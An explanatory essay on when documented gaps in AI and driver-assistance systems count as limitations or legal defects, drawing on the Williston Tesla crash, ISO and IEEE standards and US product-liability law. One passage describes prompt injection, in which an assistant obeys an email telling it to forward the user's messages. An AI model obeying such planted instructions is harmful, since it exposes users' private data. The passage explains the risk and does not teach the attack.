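# When a documented capability gap counts as a defect in an AI system

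## What is the difference between a limitation and a defect?

AI products ship with written accounts of what they cannot do reliably. A carmaker's owner's manual lists the roads where drivers should not use the steering assistant. A language model developer publishes a report on the attacks that still work against its latest model. Each entry describes a capability gap, a situation in which the system does not reliably do what a safe or correct result requires. Many gaps are limitations, which a buyer accepts along with the product's benefits. Others are defects, which the maker must fix, recall or pay for. Documenting a gap does not by itself determine whether it is a limitation or a defect.

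### A steering system that works on the wrong roads

Suppose a car can keep itself in its lane. In the manual, the maker restricts this feature to highways, but the driver can switch it on anywhere with painted lines. If the car then crashes on an unsuitable road, the fault might lie with the driver, the manual or the design.

On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across US Highway 27A, and a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph struck its trailer and passed underneath, killing the car's driver. He had switched on Autopilot, which combines Autosteer, Tesla's lane-keeping system, with a cruise control that adjusts speed to the vehicle ahead. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

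Tesla had written in the manual that Autosteer was for freeways and highways "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". US-27A has a median but no such ramps, and local roads meet it directly, yet Autosteer worked there. The software required a latched seat belt and visible lane markings before it would engage, but not a particular class of road. The NTSB calls restrictions like the seat belt and lane marking requirements hard constraints, because the system imposes them automatically. It calls restrictions like the manual's limit on road type soft constraints, because they are only cautions to the driver.

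The driver, the manual and Tesla can each be faulted. The driver had Autopilot on for 37 minutes of his last trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The manual was not entirely clear, because one of its warnings approved "highways and limited-access roads", which someone driving on US Highway 27A could fairly take as permission. Tesla also chose not to make the car enforce the road restriction.

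The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it said resulted from overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by permitting prolonged driver disengagement and use that went against Tesla's own guidance. The agency does not assign liability, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Others must decide whether the gap was a *defect*, and they start from legal categories that predate the technology.

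### Three kinds of product defect

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements. Courts rely on them heavily, although they are not binding. The third Restatement on products liability (1998), excerpted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, lists three ways a product can be defective when it is sold.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of a soda bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass, which means the bottle does not match its blueprint. A design defect is a fault in the blueprint itself. Under the Restatement, a product has a design defect if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the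 foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving out that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The test for the third kind, a warning defect, is the same except that reasonable instructions or warnings take the place of the alternative design.

The category of defect affects what an injured person has to prove. Someone hurt when a bottle explodes because of a manufacturing defect does not have to show that the bottler was careless. But a claim against a product's design usually requires showing that the maker should have chosen a different one, which takes experts, documents and money.

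Lawyers usually argue that a trained model's errors are design defects rather than manufacturing defects. A company trains a model once and then copies it, so a copy that fails to recognise a truck is the same as every other copy, and there is no correctly made one to compare it with. There is also no failed part to identify. An article from CLM, an association of insurance-claims professionals, contrasts a model's millions of parameters with a ruptured brake line, which an engineer can find and photograph. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), plaintiffs increasingly aim their complaints at design choices in the system around the model, such as its guardrails and default settings, and at how it was marketed.

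Mark Geistfeld, the American Law Institute's reporter on AI liability, argues in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026) that the third Restatement's wording on manufacturing defects could cover far more than its drafters expected. An airbag's maker intends it to deploy when certain physical triggers occur. If the airbag meets that specification and a passenger is still hurt, it has not departed from the maker's intention. But developers of AI safety measures tend to write their objectives as outcomes to prevent, such as "do not crash". Every crash then departs from the developer's intention and counts as a malfunction, however careful the work was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" and argues that it is a reason to change the test, since it would punish companies for adding safeguards.

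The argument that a filter's miss is a defect depends on treating the goal of catching all harmful material as the filter's design. A developer who publishes an expected miss rate has arguably stated a more modest aim, to catch most harmful material, and a single miss is consistent with that aim. If so, whether the gap is a limitation or a defect could depend on what the developer wrote about it.

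American courts are still deciding case by case, most recently over chatbots, whether software is a "product" at all. In *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs*, Lubin (2025) surveyed the fifty states and found that some limit the term to tangible things, some read it more broadly and others leave it undefined. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive, by contrast, counts software and AI as products.

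### Errors without a wrong line of code

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software. When a tester finds a wrong output, someone can trace it to the faulty instruction and correct it. Developers of a learned system instead show it many examples, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters until the outputs match the examples as closely as possible. Nobody knows what most of the individual parameters mean.

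Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs and labels a cat as a dog. The error can't be traced to a particular place in the code, so there is nothing to repair in the usual sense. Developers can retrain the network, but it will always misclassify some pictures. One failed test therefore proves very little, and the program's owner may be quite content with one error in 10,000 cases.

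Learned systems can also have ordinary bugs, which *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) traces to the program's code, the underlying software framework or the data. But a wrong classification alone is not evidence of a bug. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), many experts would as readily call such errors a feature of machine learning as a bug. That may be right as engineering, but it is little comfort to the person harmed, and the same work notes that these errors, like bugs, make it hard to establish what caused a harm and who is at fault.

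If single errors prove nothing, the natural move is to judge the system by its error rate. Wiesbrock shows that this is less simple than it sounds. Suppose the maker promises a German customer 90% accuracy, and the program in fact recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester picks 900 cats and 100 dogs:

(900 × 95% + 100 × 85%) / 1,000 = 94%

A second tester picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and gets 86%. The first tester reports that the program meets the promised accuracy, and the second reports that it doesn't. Both calculated correctly. Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, and with that mixture the accuracy is 90.7%, which barely meets the promise. The same program would fail in a country with many more dogs than cats. An accuracy figure has no definite meaning until someone specifies the conditions of use and how often each occurs.

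### Terms for cars, filters and language models

A driving system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to work, such as road type, speed, weather and light. In the Williston case, Autosteer would activate on roads outside the domain described in Tesla's manual.

In *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, based on how the system and the driver divide the work. At Level 2, which includes the Autopilot system in the Williston crash, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stands ready to intervene at any moment. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the complete driving task while it is engaged, though at Level 3 a person must still take over on request. The level therefore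 affects whether a failure to detect a truck counts as a defect. At Level 2, the maker can argue that the driver was responsible for catching such failures. But people are bad at passively monitoring automation, as the NTSB pointed out, citing a long line of research.

A miss, or *false negative*, is a failure to react to something that is there, and a *false positive* is a reaction to something that isn't. Reducing one tends to increase the other. The Tesla's cruise control could brake for an object that it could not classify as a vehicle, but only if both the camera and the radar detected the object. A rule like that spares drivers from sudden braking for shadows and overhead signs, but it also means the car doesn't brake for some real obstacles.

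The same tradeoff is easier to see in a *content filter*, a program that scores text or images for harmfulness and blocks whatever scores above a chosen threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the filter misses less abuse but blocks more innocent posts.

Language models have a different sort of gap once they are capable of *tool use*, which means acting through other software by running code, sending email or browsing the web. Such work requires a model to read material from strangers, and it may wrongly follow an instruction that someone has planted there, which is called *prompt injection*. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox might find a message containing "forward the last ten emails to this address" and do so. Wiesbrock's remedy, a test set that mirrors ordinary use, gives limited help here because an attacker looks for the rare input that works and then sends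 it repeatedly.

### Documented and disclosed

Makers record gaps in several places, each with different readers. Internal test records reach the maker's staff and, after a lawsuit or an investigation, perhaps some outsiders. A manual reaches the buyer of a car, but not necessarily someone who borrows it. An interface message reaches people while they are using the product. Contract terms bind customers who click "accept", usually without reading them. A *model card* or *system card*, the report that a developer publishes about a model's tested abilities and risks, mostly reaches researchers, journalists and companies that build on the model. Bystanders whom a gap may harm, such as a cyclist in the next lane or someone whose private email an AI assistant forwards, receive none of these.

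A gap is *documented* once somebody has written it down, and *disclosed* only when the maker has described it to users. A weakness that appears only in a test log is documented but undisclosed. That may be the worst position for a maker, because the Restatement's tests for design and warnings depend on whether a risk was foreseeable, and a dated log is good evidence that the maker foresaw this one.

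A company can disclose a limitation more or less clearly. Tesla put its road restriction in a ten-page section of the manual that contained 16 warnings and 4 cautions. The dashboard message that the driver received seven times on his last trip was "Hold Steering Wheel", which did not mention the road restriction. The software classed US-27A as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there. The NTSB could not tell whether the driver had never learned of the guidance or had ignored it. A list of approved roads also does not, on its own, explain why other roads are dangerous. In this case, the danger was that the car could not reliably detect traffic crossing its path.

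Contract terms are different because they are often meant to shift the loss, not to inform anyone. Developers offer most software "as is" and disclaim all liability for it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* compares this practice with the disclaimers that once covered physical goods, until courts threw them out. For nearly fifty years, contract law governed almost all consumer disputes over software. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, concedes that this is changing.

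### Four candidate criteria

If documentation does not determine whether a limitation is a defect, some other criterion must. There are four main candidates, and how the Williston car is classified depends on which one is used.

Under the first standard, breach of specification, a gap is a defect when the system fails to meet its requirements. By this standard, Autopilot's failure to identify a truck crossing the car's path was not a defect, because Tesla had not designed it to identify one. The worry is that a maker can keep gaps from counting as defects by promising very little.

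The second is breach of expectation, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The manual lowers that expectation, but half an hour of the car steering itself without trouble raises it.

The third criterion is unreasonable risk. A gap is a defect if the danger it creates outweighs the product's benefits, regardless of what anyone specified or expected. The product in this case did have real benefits. On a test track, the same model's automatic braking avoided most rear-end collisions, though it did not respond effectively to crossing vehicles.

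The last is whether a better design was available, meaning a feasible change that would have reduced the harm without unacceptable drawbacks. Tesla's software already used GPS, commercial map data and camera readings of speed signs to identify the type of road. Tesla could probably have kept Autosteer from engaging on US-27A without adding a sensor. The drawback is that attentive drivers who used Autosteer on such roads and never had a crash would have lost it there.

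## When do engineers call a gap a defect?

Engineers traditionally call a product defective when it departs from what its makers wrote about it. That definition works well for a bolt or a payroll program, but less well for a camera that has to recognise whatever turns up on a road. The car industry has added a test based on how much danger a gap leaves.

A driver-assistance system that relies on a forward camera may fail to detect a truck stopped in the lane when the sun is low and straight ahead, because the camera loses contrast. Sun glare is one of the conditions in a federal investigation of Tesla's driver assistance. Nothing in the car has broken, and whether the camera has a defect depends on which engineering standard one applies.

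### Falling short of a specification

The *Standard Classification for Software Anomalies* (IEEE 1044), published by the engineering association IEEE (2010), defines a defect strictly, as an imperfection in a piece of work that does not meet its requirements or specifications and needs to be repaired or replaced. An error is a human action, such as a programmer's slip that leaves a defect in the code. If the running program hits that defect and fails, the defect also counts as a fault. A failure is an event in which the system does not perform a required function within specified limits.

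IEEE uses a separate word, "problem", for the difficulty a person experiences after an unsatisfactory encounter with a system, and its standard does not cover how to classify problems. A driver whose car heads for a stopped truck has a problem, but whether there was also a failure depends on the specified limits. IEEE tells each organisation to choose the specification, contract or plan that sets those limits. The organisation responsible for the software also rates the severity of a defect from its own perspective. IEEE made the standard inactive in March 2020, so it is better evidence of how engineers have used these terms than of any current rule.

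The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a defect somewhat more widely in ISO 9000, its vocabulary for quality management. The 2015 edition, as reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) glossary entry *Defect*, defines it as a "nonconformity related to an intended or specified use". A nonconformity is any failure to meet a requirement. A bracket on a machine painted the wrong shade of grey might be a nonconformity without being a defect, because the colour doesn't affect how anyone uses the machine.

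One of the definition's two notes warns that the distinction between a defect and a nonconformity has legal connotations, particularly for product liability. If an engineer writes "defect" in a test report, a plaintiff's lawyer may be able to use it against the company, which gives companies a reason to prefer "known limitation". The other note says that information from the provider, such as operating instructions, can affect the use that the customer intends. Those instructions can therefore affect what counts as a defect.

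ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced the 2015 edition in May 2026 and changed some definitions. In the French text of the new edition, ISO's *Management de la qualité* (2026), a requirement is a need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory. "Generally implied" means the organisation and the interested parties customarily take the need or expectation for granted, so a requirement can exist even if no one has written it down.

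Under a purely written standard, someone can remove a defect by editing the specification, without improving the system. Suppose the camera's specification reads "detect a stationary vehicle at 100 metres in daylight". The low-sun failure is then a defect. Someone then adds "except when the sun is within 15 degrees of the camera's line of sight". The next evening, the same car with the same software misses the same truck, but the failure no longer counts as a defect.

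Such an edit doesn't always remove the defect, even by the engineers' own definitions. Under IEEE's definition, a specification can itself contain defects, including omissions. If a higher-level document requires the car to avoid stopped vehicles on highways, the new exception may conflict with it. Under ISO's wording, an exception in an internal document also wouldn't remove an expectation that everybody takes for granted. Most drivers probably expect a car that brakes for trucks to do so on a sunny evening. But people can disagree about what is generally implied, so ISO's wider definition loses some of the precision that makes a written specification attractive.

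Narrowing a specification can also be honest. Engineers post weight limits on bridges and don't call a bridge defective for being unable to carry more. The low-sun exception is a problem because the car keeps driving toward a low sun with the system switched on.

### One bug report in three

People apply the word "bug" inconsistently even to ordinary software, where they can inspect the code and often compare it with a document. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, examined 7,401 issue reports that developers had already accepted and resolved in five open-source Java projects. The researchers compared each report's label with the work developers did in response, and counted the report as a bug only if developers resolved it by correcting what the code did.

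Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% turned out not to be bugs: 9.0% led to improvements in features that already worked, 5.1% to changes in documentation, 3.9% to new features and 2.8% to a reorganisation of the code. The remaining 13.0% were a mixture that included tests and clean-up work. The opposite mistake was much rarer, with 2.8% of the reports filed as feature requests turning out to be bugs.

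One example from Herzig and colleagues resembles the problem of the edited specification. A user of Tomcat, a web server, complained that the program ignored a setting. The developers resolved the complaint by correcting the setting's spelling in the documentation, which removed the mismatch without changing the program's behavior. The researchers classified this as a documentation issue, which seems right, but the user was also right that the program did not do what the instructions said it would.

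The boundary between a defect and an improvement depends on the definition used. The researchers classed a request to bring an existing feature into line with its specification as an improvement, whereas under IEEE's definition that mismatch is a defect. Even with the same rules, they sometimes classified reports differently. One researcher flagged 3,093 reports as mislabelled, and a second, who hadn't seen the first one's answers, put 340 of them in a different category. The two then settled these cases together.

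Part of the 33.8% comes from the design of the reporting forms. Many bug-tracking programs select "bug" by default, and one of the two in the study offered few other labels. The researchers suspect that the main cause is a difference in viewpoint between users, who report whatever disappoints them as a bug, and developers, who rarely bother to correct the label after fixing the issue. The figure is also old and comes from only five projects. The sample contains only reports that developers had agreed to act on, so it leaves out complaints they rejected because the software was working as intended. Those are the harder cases, and the ones that most resemble a dispute over a documented gap.

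### Asking what a person could see

A trained component may have no adequate specification to compare it with. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) point out in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that developers use machine learning for vision because they cannot specify the task clearly. Nobody can list the pixel patterns that make up a truck. A developer can write the requirement "recognise trucks", but no system will do so in every image. "Recognise 99% of the trucks in this test set" is achievable, but a system could meet that requirement while missing every truck photographed against a low sun, if those trucks made up less than 1% of the total. The training images serve as a kind of specification by example, but they don't establish what the system should do with an image unlike any of them.

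One proposed solution is to base the missing requirement on human perception. If people can still recognise what is in an image after it has been changed, the machine should be able to as well. This requirement covers far more than the nearly invisible alterations that researchers had mostly used to test image classifiers. The main task is to find out how much an image can change before people no longer recognise what is in it.

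The researchers began with 50 ways of altering an image, taken from two software collections, and checked them against a list of hazards for computer vision. They ended up with eight, including frost, blur, brightness and random noise. Next they needed a common scale, because a setting that ruins a bright photograph may improve a dark one. They based it on *visual information fidelity* (VIF), an existing measure of how much picture quality survives an alteration. A VIF of 1 means that the quality is as good as the original's. They defined the visual change as

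Δv = 1 − VIF

and set it to zero when people cannot see the alteration or when it improves the picture. A higher Δv means a more damaged image.

About 2,000 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at the pictures. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant chose between "car" and "not car". Each type of alteration had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. The researchers sorted the results by Δv and set the limit of the requirement at the point where people began to perform significantly worse than they did on the originals.

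People were as accurate on frosted pictures as on clean ones up to a Δv of 0.84, so a system must be too. The system should also be consistent, which means that up to a Δv of 0.91, frost should not change its answers more often than a barely noticeable alteration does. The consistency test doesn't need correct labels, so engineers can run it on new, unlabeled images.

Testing a system is then mostly a matter of sampling. Hu and colleagues tried ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on pictures with random noise. They drew 200 batches of 50 images and estimated that noise reduced its accuracy by 0.0045, or slightly under half a percentage point, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass, the system had to show with 95% confidence that there was no loss at all. The upper end of the estimate was

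0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145

which is above zero, so ResNet50 failed. The result is less damning than it sounds. The estimated loss is smaller than its own standard deviation and could be an accident of sampling. ResNet50 failed because the test puts the burden of proof on the system, which is a sensible choice for a safety requirement but also a choice that someone had to make.

The method produces a requirement that an engineer can check and that the maker didn't invent to suit its own product. But the human data determine only how much change a system must tolerate, and the accuracy it must maintain is its own accuracy on clean images. In one of the paper's illustrations, a classifier meets the accuracy requirement by getting a third of the original pictures and a third of the altered ones right. The limits on change also depend on the pictures used. With a set of much smaller, blurrier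 images, the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own cameras.

Low sun dazzles people too, so a requirement based only on human performance would allow the camera to fail once the glare was so bad that a person couldn't see either. But a dazzled driver usually knows it, and can lower the visor or slow down. A fair comparison would have to include these responses, which a test that briefly shows people still photographs does not measure.

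### Hazards when nothing has broken

Car engineers use the standard ISO 26262 for hazards that arise when electronics malfunction, as when a chip fails or a program crashes. The dazzled camera is working as designed, so it falls under a different standard, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, which ISO published in 2022. Engineers who use ISO 21448 ask whether a system creates an unreasonable risk even when it works as designed.

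Engineers call the underlying weakness a *functional insufficiency*. It can be a performance limit, such as a camera sensor that can't capture a very bright sky and a dark truck in the same image. It can also be a gap in the specification, such as a missing requirement that the system detect when the camera is dazzled. The weakness has no effect until a *triggering condition* activates it, here a low sun straight ahead, and the car behaves hazardously by failing to brake. This causes harm only if something is in the lane and the driver doesn't intervene.

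ISO 21448 covers insufficiencies in a system's specification as well as in its performance. If a team responds to the glare problem by excluding low sun from the requirements but leaves the system available at sunset, it has arguably moved the insufficiency from the camera to the specification, where the standard still counts it.

The engineers generally start by describing what the function does and its operational design domain, the conditions it is meant for. They ask what could go wrong, how badly someone could be hurt, and whether the driver or anyone else could prevent it. They then look for weaknesses and triggers that might cause such harm, change the design where the risk is too high, and test both known scenarios and, as far as possible, unknown ones. They sort the scenarios into four areas to keep track of them.

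| Area | Scenarios | Low-sun example | What engineers aim to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Sun high overhead; the camera sees the truck | Confirm it and keep it that way |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Sun low ahead; test drivers have reported missed trucks | Reduce the risk until it is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Low sun reflected off a wet road beneath a white trailer, which nobody has tried | Search for such cases and show that few remain |
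| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Untested light that the camera handles well | Nothing urgent, though testing may move it to area 1 |

The glare problem was in area 3 until a test driver first reported it. It then moved to area 2, where the team has to deal with it. The team could add a radar, which sunlight does not dazzle, or use a camera with a wider range between dark and bright. The software could recognise a washed-out picture, warn the driver in good time and slow the car. It could also switch the function off whenever the time, the map and the car's heading indicate that the sun is in front of the lens. If tests then show that the remaining risk is acceptable, the scenario moves to area 1.

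Area 3 is harder, since a team can't list what it doesn't know about. It can estimate how often surprises still occur, and the arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose the team will accept at most one missed vehicle per 100,000 hours of driving into a low sun. If misses occur at random at exactly that rate, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−T / 100,000)

For this to fall to 5%, T has to be about 300,000 hours. The team must drive that long toward a low sun without a miss before it can claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no worse than its limit. If low sun made up 1% of ordinary driving, that would take 30 million hours of ordinary driving. In practice, teams seek out sunsets or simulate them. Simulation raises a problem similar to the one with the cats and dogs, because the result is only as good as the match between simulated and real conditions.

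ISO 21448 also requires engineers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Some misuse triggers the hazard directly, such as switching the system on where it was not designed to operate. Other misuse removes a safeguard against failure, as when a driver stops watching the road. The Williston crash, six years before the standard was published, involved both. An engineer applying the standard could not ignore either just because the manual prohibited it.

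Makers are supposed to keep monitoring their cars after they go on sale. Years later, a crash report can reveal a scenario from area 3, and the maker then has to evaluate the risk again. A gap that was tolerable while it was unknown may no longer be tolerable, even though the car has not changed.

ISO 21448 contains fairly little about how to build a neural network. ISO/PAS 8800, *Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in 2024, adds guidance on this for road vehicles. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs of an AI component as well as by faults in its software or hardware. Engineers start from what the vehicle must do safely, then derive requirements for the component and, from those, for its data. They specify, check and maintain the dataset much as they would a part.

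For the dazzled camera, the team would have to work out which combinations of sun angle, weather and vehicle type the data ought to include, and check whether they are there. If the training set contains 40,000 trucks and only a dozen are in front of a low sun, the engineers have found a gap they can fix by collecting more pictures. This is a little like ordinary software, where a tester can trace a wrong output to something specific, except that more pictures make a correct answer more likely without guaranteeing one. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for developers to argue, with evidence, that the component is safe enough for its job, but it sets no universal pass mark.

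### Design before warnings

In the low-sun example, the cheapest response is a sentence in the manual telling drivers not to rely on the system at sunset. Machinery engineers have long put that option last. Under ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery safety, which dates in its present form from 2010, designers reduce risk in a fixed order. They first try to remove the hazard through design. Where they can't, they add safeguards. Last, they provide information for use, which includes manuals, labels and warning signals, to tell people about the risk that remains.

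The designer of a metal press might first limit its force or opening so that it cannot crush a hand. If the job needs full force and a wide opening, the designer adds a guard or a light beam that stops the press when someone reaches in. A sign then warns of any remaining danger, but it cannot replace a guard that the designer could have fitted.

The reasoning is based on what each measure needs in order to work. A press too weak to crush a hand protects everyone, including an apprentice on the first day and someone who can't read a warning sign. A guard protects people as long as it works and nobody removes it. A warning protects only those who see it, understand it, remember it at the right moment and have time to act. At highway speed, a driver who has just learned that the camera is dazzled may have only a few seconds.

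ISO 12100 covers machines rather than cars, but its order is easy to apply to cars, and the EU AI Act has a similar one for high-risk systems. In the camera example, adding the radar or the better sensor belongs to the first step, as does lowering the top speed if that lets the car stop within the distance the camera can still see. Software that detects glare and hands control back in time is a safeguard, as is a check that the driver is watching, and the sentence in the manual comes last.

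A limitation stated in the manual shows that the maker carried out the final step, but not whether anyone seriously tried the earlier ones, which matters more under ISO 12100. If the engineers examined a radar and found that it made the car brake for overhead signs every few miles, the warning may describe a real residual risk. If the software could already recognise a washed-out image and the maker left the system running anyway, the maker used a warning in place of a safeguard.

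The order isn't absolute. Designers may keep a hazard that the machine's purpose requires, such as a saw's sharp blade. They may also weigh whether a measure is practicable. Most disagreements are about that, because an extra sensor adds to the cost of every car, and a system that switches itself off each evening will annoy many people who would have used it carefully.

### Acceptable to whom?

All of these methods leave some risk, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable. One objection is that this person works for the manufacturer. ISO 21448 sets no maximum number of missed trucks, and the manufacturer proposes the criterion, picks the tests and interprets the results. It can set a lenient limit, meet it and announce that it has followed an international standard. On this view, calling the residual risk acceptable is just a longer way of editing the specification to permit the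 gap.

A criterion based on total harm is particularly easy to abuse. Suppose a system prevents 50 crashes a year across a fleet by braking for traffic that drivers had overlooked, but leads to 5 others in low sun because drivers trusted it. There are 45 fewer crashes overall, so the system passes any test of overall benefit. The people in the 5 crashes could still ask why it stayed on when glare blinded the camera. Switching it off in glare might have prevented most of those 5 while still preventing nearly all of the 50. The overall total can justify selling the system, but it doesn't settle whether the maker should have fixed this gap.

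But the maker has less freedom than the objection suggests. ISO defines unreasonable risk by what society considers unacceptable, so a company can't show that a risk is reasonable just by reporting that its own managers were comfortable with it. This definition is vague, but it refers to a standard outside the company. Engineers are also supposed to justify the criterion, often by comparison with a careful human driver or with systems already on the road, and to set it before they evaluate the results. If a team relaxes the limit after poor test results, there is a record of the change.

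Public authorities sometimes suggest a number. The European Commission's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but allow manufacturers to justify other measures. By the arithmetic above, demonstrating that rate through driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, so a manufacturer would still have to base much of its argument on simulations and test scenarios. The rules also do not cover systems that rely on the driver to watch the road, such as the one in the low-sun example.

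The objection is right that the maker decides first, but a regulator or a court can reject the maker's criterion. The standards also add something to the maker's decision, because an engineering team that has followed ISO 21448 and ISO 12100 will have produced a detailed account of which fixes it considered for the dazzled camera and why it rejected them.

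## What do users have a right to expect from a system with known gaps?

A driver whose car fails to detect a stopped truck at sunset has probably never heard of ISO 21448 and doesn't know what risk the engineers accepted, but does have some idea of what the car was supposed to do. American courts based their first general test for defective products on such expectations, and European law uses a version of it today.

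### From whiskey to wheel assemblies

Section 402A of the American Law Institute's second Restatement of torts, published in 1965, makes sellers of unreasonably dangerous products liable for the harm those products cause, however careful the sellers were. Under comment i, an explanatory note to the section, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than the ordinary consumer who buys it would expect, given what people in the community generally know. Whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous just because it makes people drunk, since everyone knows that it does, but it is if it contains a dangerous impurity.

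*The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) recounts that almost every state adopted section 402A within a few years. The consumer expectations test works for whiskey because anyone can compare a bad bottle with good ones. It works less well for a dangerous design, because every unit is the same. Comment i also has an awkward consequence in design cases, since the injured person's claim gets weaker as the danger gets more obvious.

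In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a man injured by a lift loader had lost at trial under the consumer-expectation test. California's Supreme Court reversed because it did not think the public's awareness of an obvious danger should reduce the manufacturer's responsibility. It gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defective. Under the first, a design is defective if the product turns out less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, whether they use it as intended or in some other way that the maker could reasonably foresee. The second weighs the design's risks against its benefits. The inclusion of foreseeable use matters for driver assistance, because a driver who switches on lane-keeping on the wrong kind of road is not using it as intended, but the maker could easily have foreseen it.

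The same court narrowed the test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). In a collision, a wheel of Terri Soule's Camaro broke loose and crushed the floor into her ankles. The court held that jurors should not have decided her case by consumer expectations, because ordinary people don't know how a wheel assembly should behave in every kind of crash. It upheld the verdict because the wrong jury instruction had not affected the result. After *Soule*, the test applies to failures that people can judge from everyday experience, even in a complicated machine. For instance, they may expect a car not to explode while idling at a stoplight.

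Other states went in many directions. Clune surveyed all fifty and the District of Columbia, and the results group roughly as follows.

| Role of consumer expectations in design cases | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| The only test | Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska, Nevada, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Vermont |
| The test, but the plaintiff must also show a reasonable alternative design | Arkansas, Indiana, North Dakota, Utah, Virginia, Wyoming |
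| The test, with evidence of risks and benefits where jurors' own experience runs out | Connecticut, Oregon |
| One of two routes open to the plaintiff | Alaska, Hawaii, New York, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Tennessee, Washington |
| Available only for some kinds of failure | Arizona, California, Colorado, Florida, Maryland, New Jersey |
| No fixed test, or one that depends on the evidence the parties bring | Illinois, Missouri |
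| Little or no role | The other 20 states and the District of Columbia |

Seven states still use the classic test alone, and 22 let a jury apply some form of it in design cases generally. Florida's place in the table is uncertain because it rests on a lower appeals court's 2020 decision, issued five years after the state's supreme court rejected risk-utility.

### What a disclosed gap does to expectations

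Suppose the low-sun crash happens in Nevada, and the manual warns that the system may not detect stopped vehicles in bright sunlight. In *Ford v. Trejo* (2017), a case about a roof that failed in a rollover, Nevada's supreme court allowed jurors to consider instructions, warnings and advertising when deciding what a reasonable consumer would expect. The carmaker can therefore show jurors the manual, and the driver can show them the television commercial in response.

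A warning lowers expectations only if ordinary people come to know what it says. In *Brown v. Sears* (2003), a federal appeals court applying Utah law held that jurors may weigh only the product dangers that ordinary, prudent people would contemplate, not those that only experts would know. A dashboard message that appears whenever the sun is low would probably meet that standard. A sentence deep in the manual might not, and a paragraph in a language model's system card almost certainly wouldn't.

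The product's name raises expectations that the documentation lowers, and it reaches far more people. Passengers, second-hand buyers and people who borrow the car learn the feature's name, and surveys of drivers suggest that the name alone affects what they think they can safely do. Selling a product also creates an expectation. In the 1963 case that introduced strict product liability to California, Justice Roger Traynor reasoned that a maker who puts a machine on the market implies that it will do its job safely.

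Experience probably teaches drivers more than either the name or the manual, and for a fairly reliable system it teaches them the wrong thing. Suppose the car fails to brake for one stopped vehicle in 10,000, and a typical driver meets five a week, or 260 a year. The chance of a year without a single miss is

(1 − 1/10,000)^260 ≈ 97%

About 97 drivers in 100 will have seen the system work every time. If the maker has sold 100,000 of these cars, together they meet 26 million stopped vehicles a year and miss about 2,600. The maker can know about the gap from its fleet data, while nearly every customer has good personal evidence that there isn't one. Drivers who read about the gap in the manual have to weigh the warning against that evidence. As the system improves, they become harder to convince, because fewer of them will ever have experienced a failure.

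Comment i refers to the consumer who buys the product, but a car can also injure a cyclist in the next lane who never bought it or read its warnings. California extended strict liability to bystanders in 1969, partly because they have no chance to inspect a product or choose a safer one. But the test still depends on someone's expectations, and either choice has an unattractive result. If the court uses the ordinary buyer's expectations, a warning the cyclist never saw reduces the cyclist's protection. If it uses the cyclist's, the same failure in the same crash could be a defect toward the cyclist and a limitation toward the driver.

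In *Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2016), Connecticut's supreme court declined to treat a smoker's awareness of danger as a bar to recovery and made it one factor among several. In all but the clearest cases, jurors there learn what a fully informed consumer would have known before buying. That consumer would know that the camera fails in low sun, and also whether the maker had software that could recognise a dazzled camera and chose not to use it. The disclosure still counts, but it no longer limits what else the jury hears.

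### How settled are expectations of AI?

The *Soule* limit raises a harder problem for AI, because people may not have expectations definite enough for a jury to apply. Much depends on how the failure is described. In *Trejo*, Ford argued that no consumer has any expectation about the strength-to-weight ratio of a car's roof. Surely none does, but people do expect a roof to give them some protection in a rollover, and the Nevada court let the jury decide, with help from experts, whether this one gave less than a reasonable consumer would expect. A carmaker could similarly argue that nobody has an expectation about a camera's contrast range when the sun is 12 degrees above the horizon, and the driver would reply that everyone expects a car that brakes for vehicles to brake for a truck.

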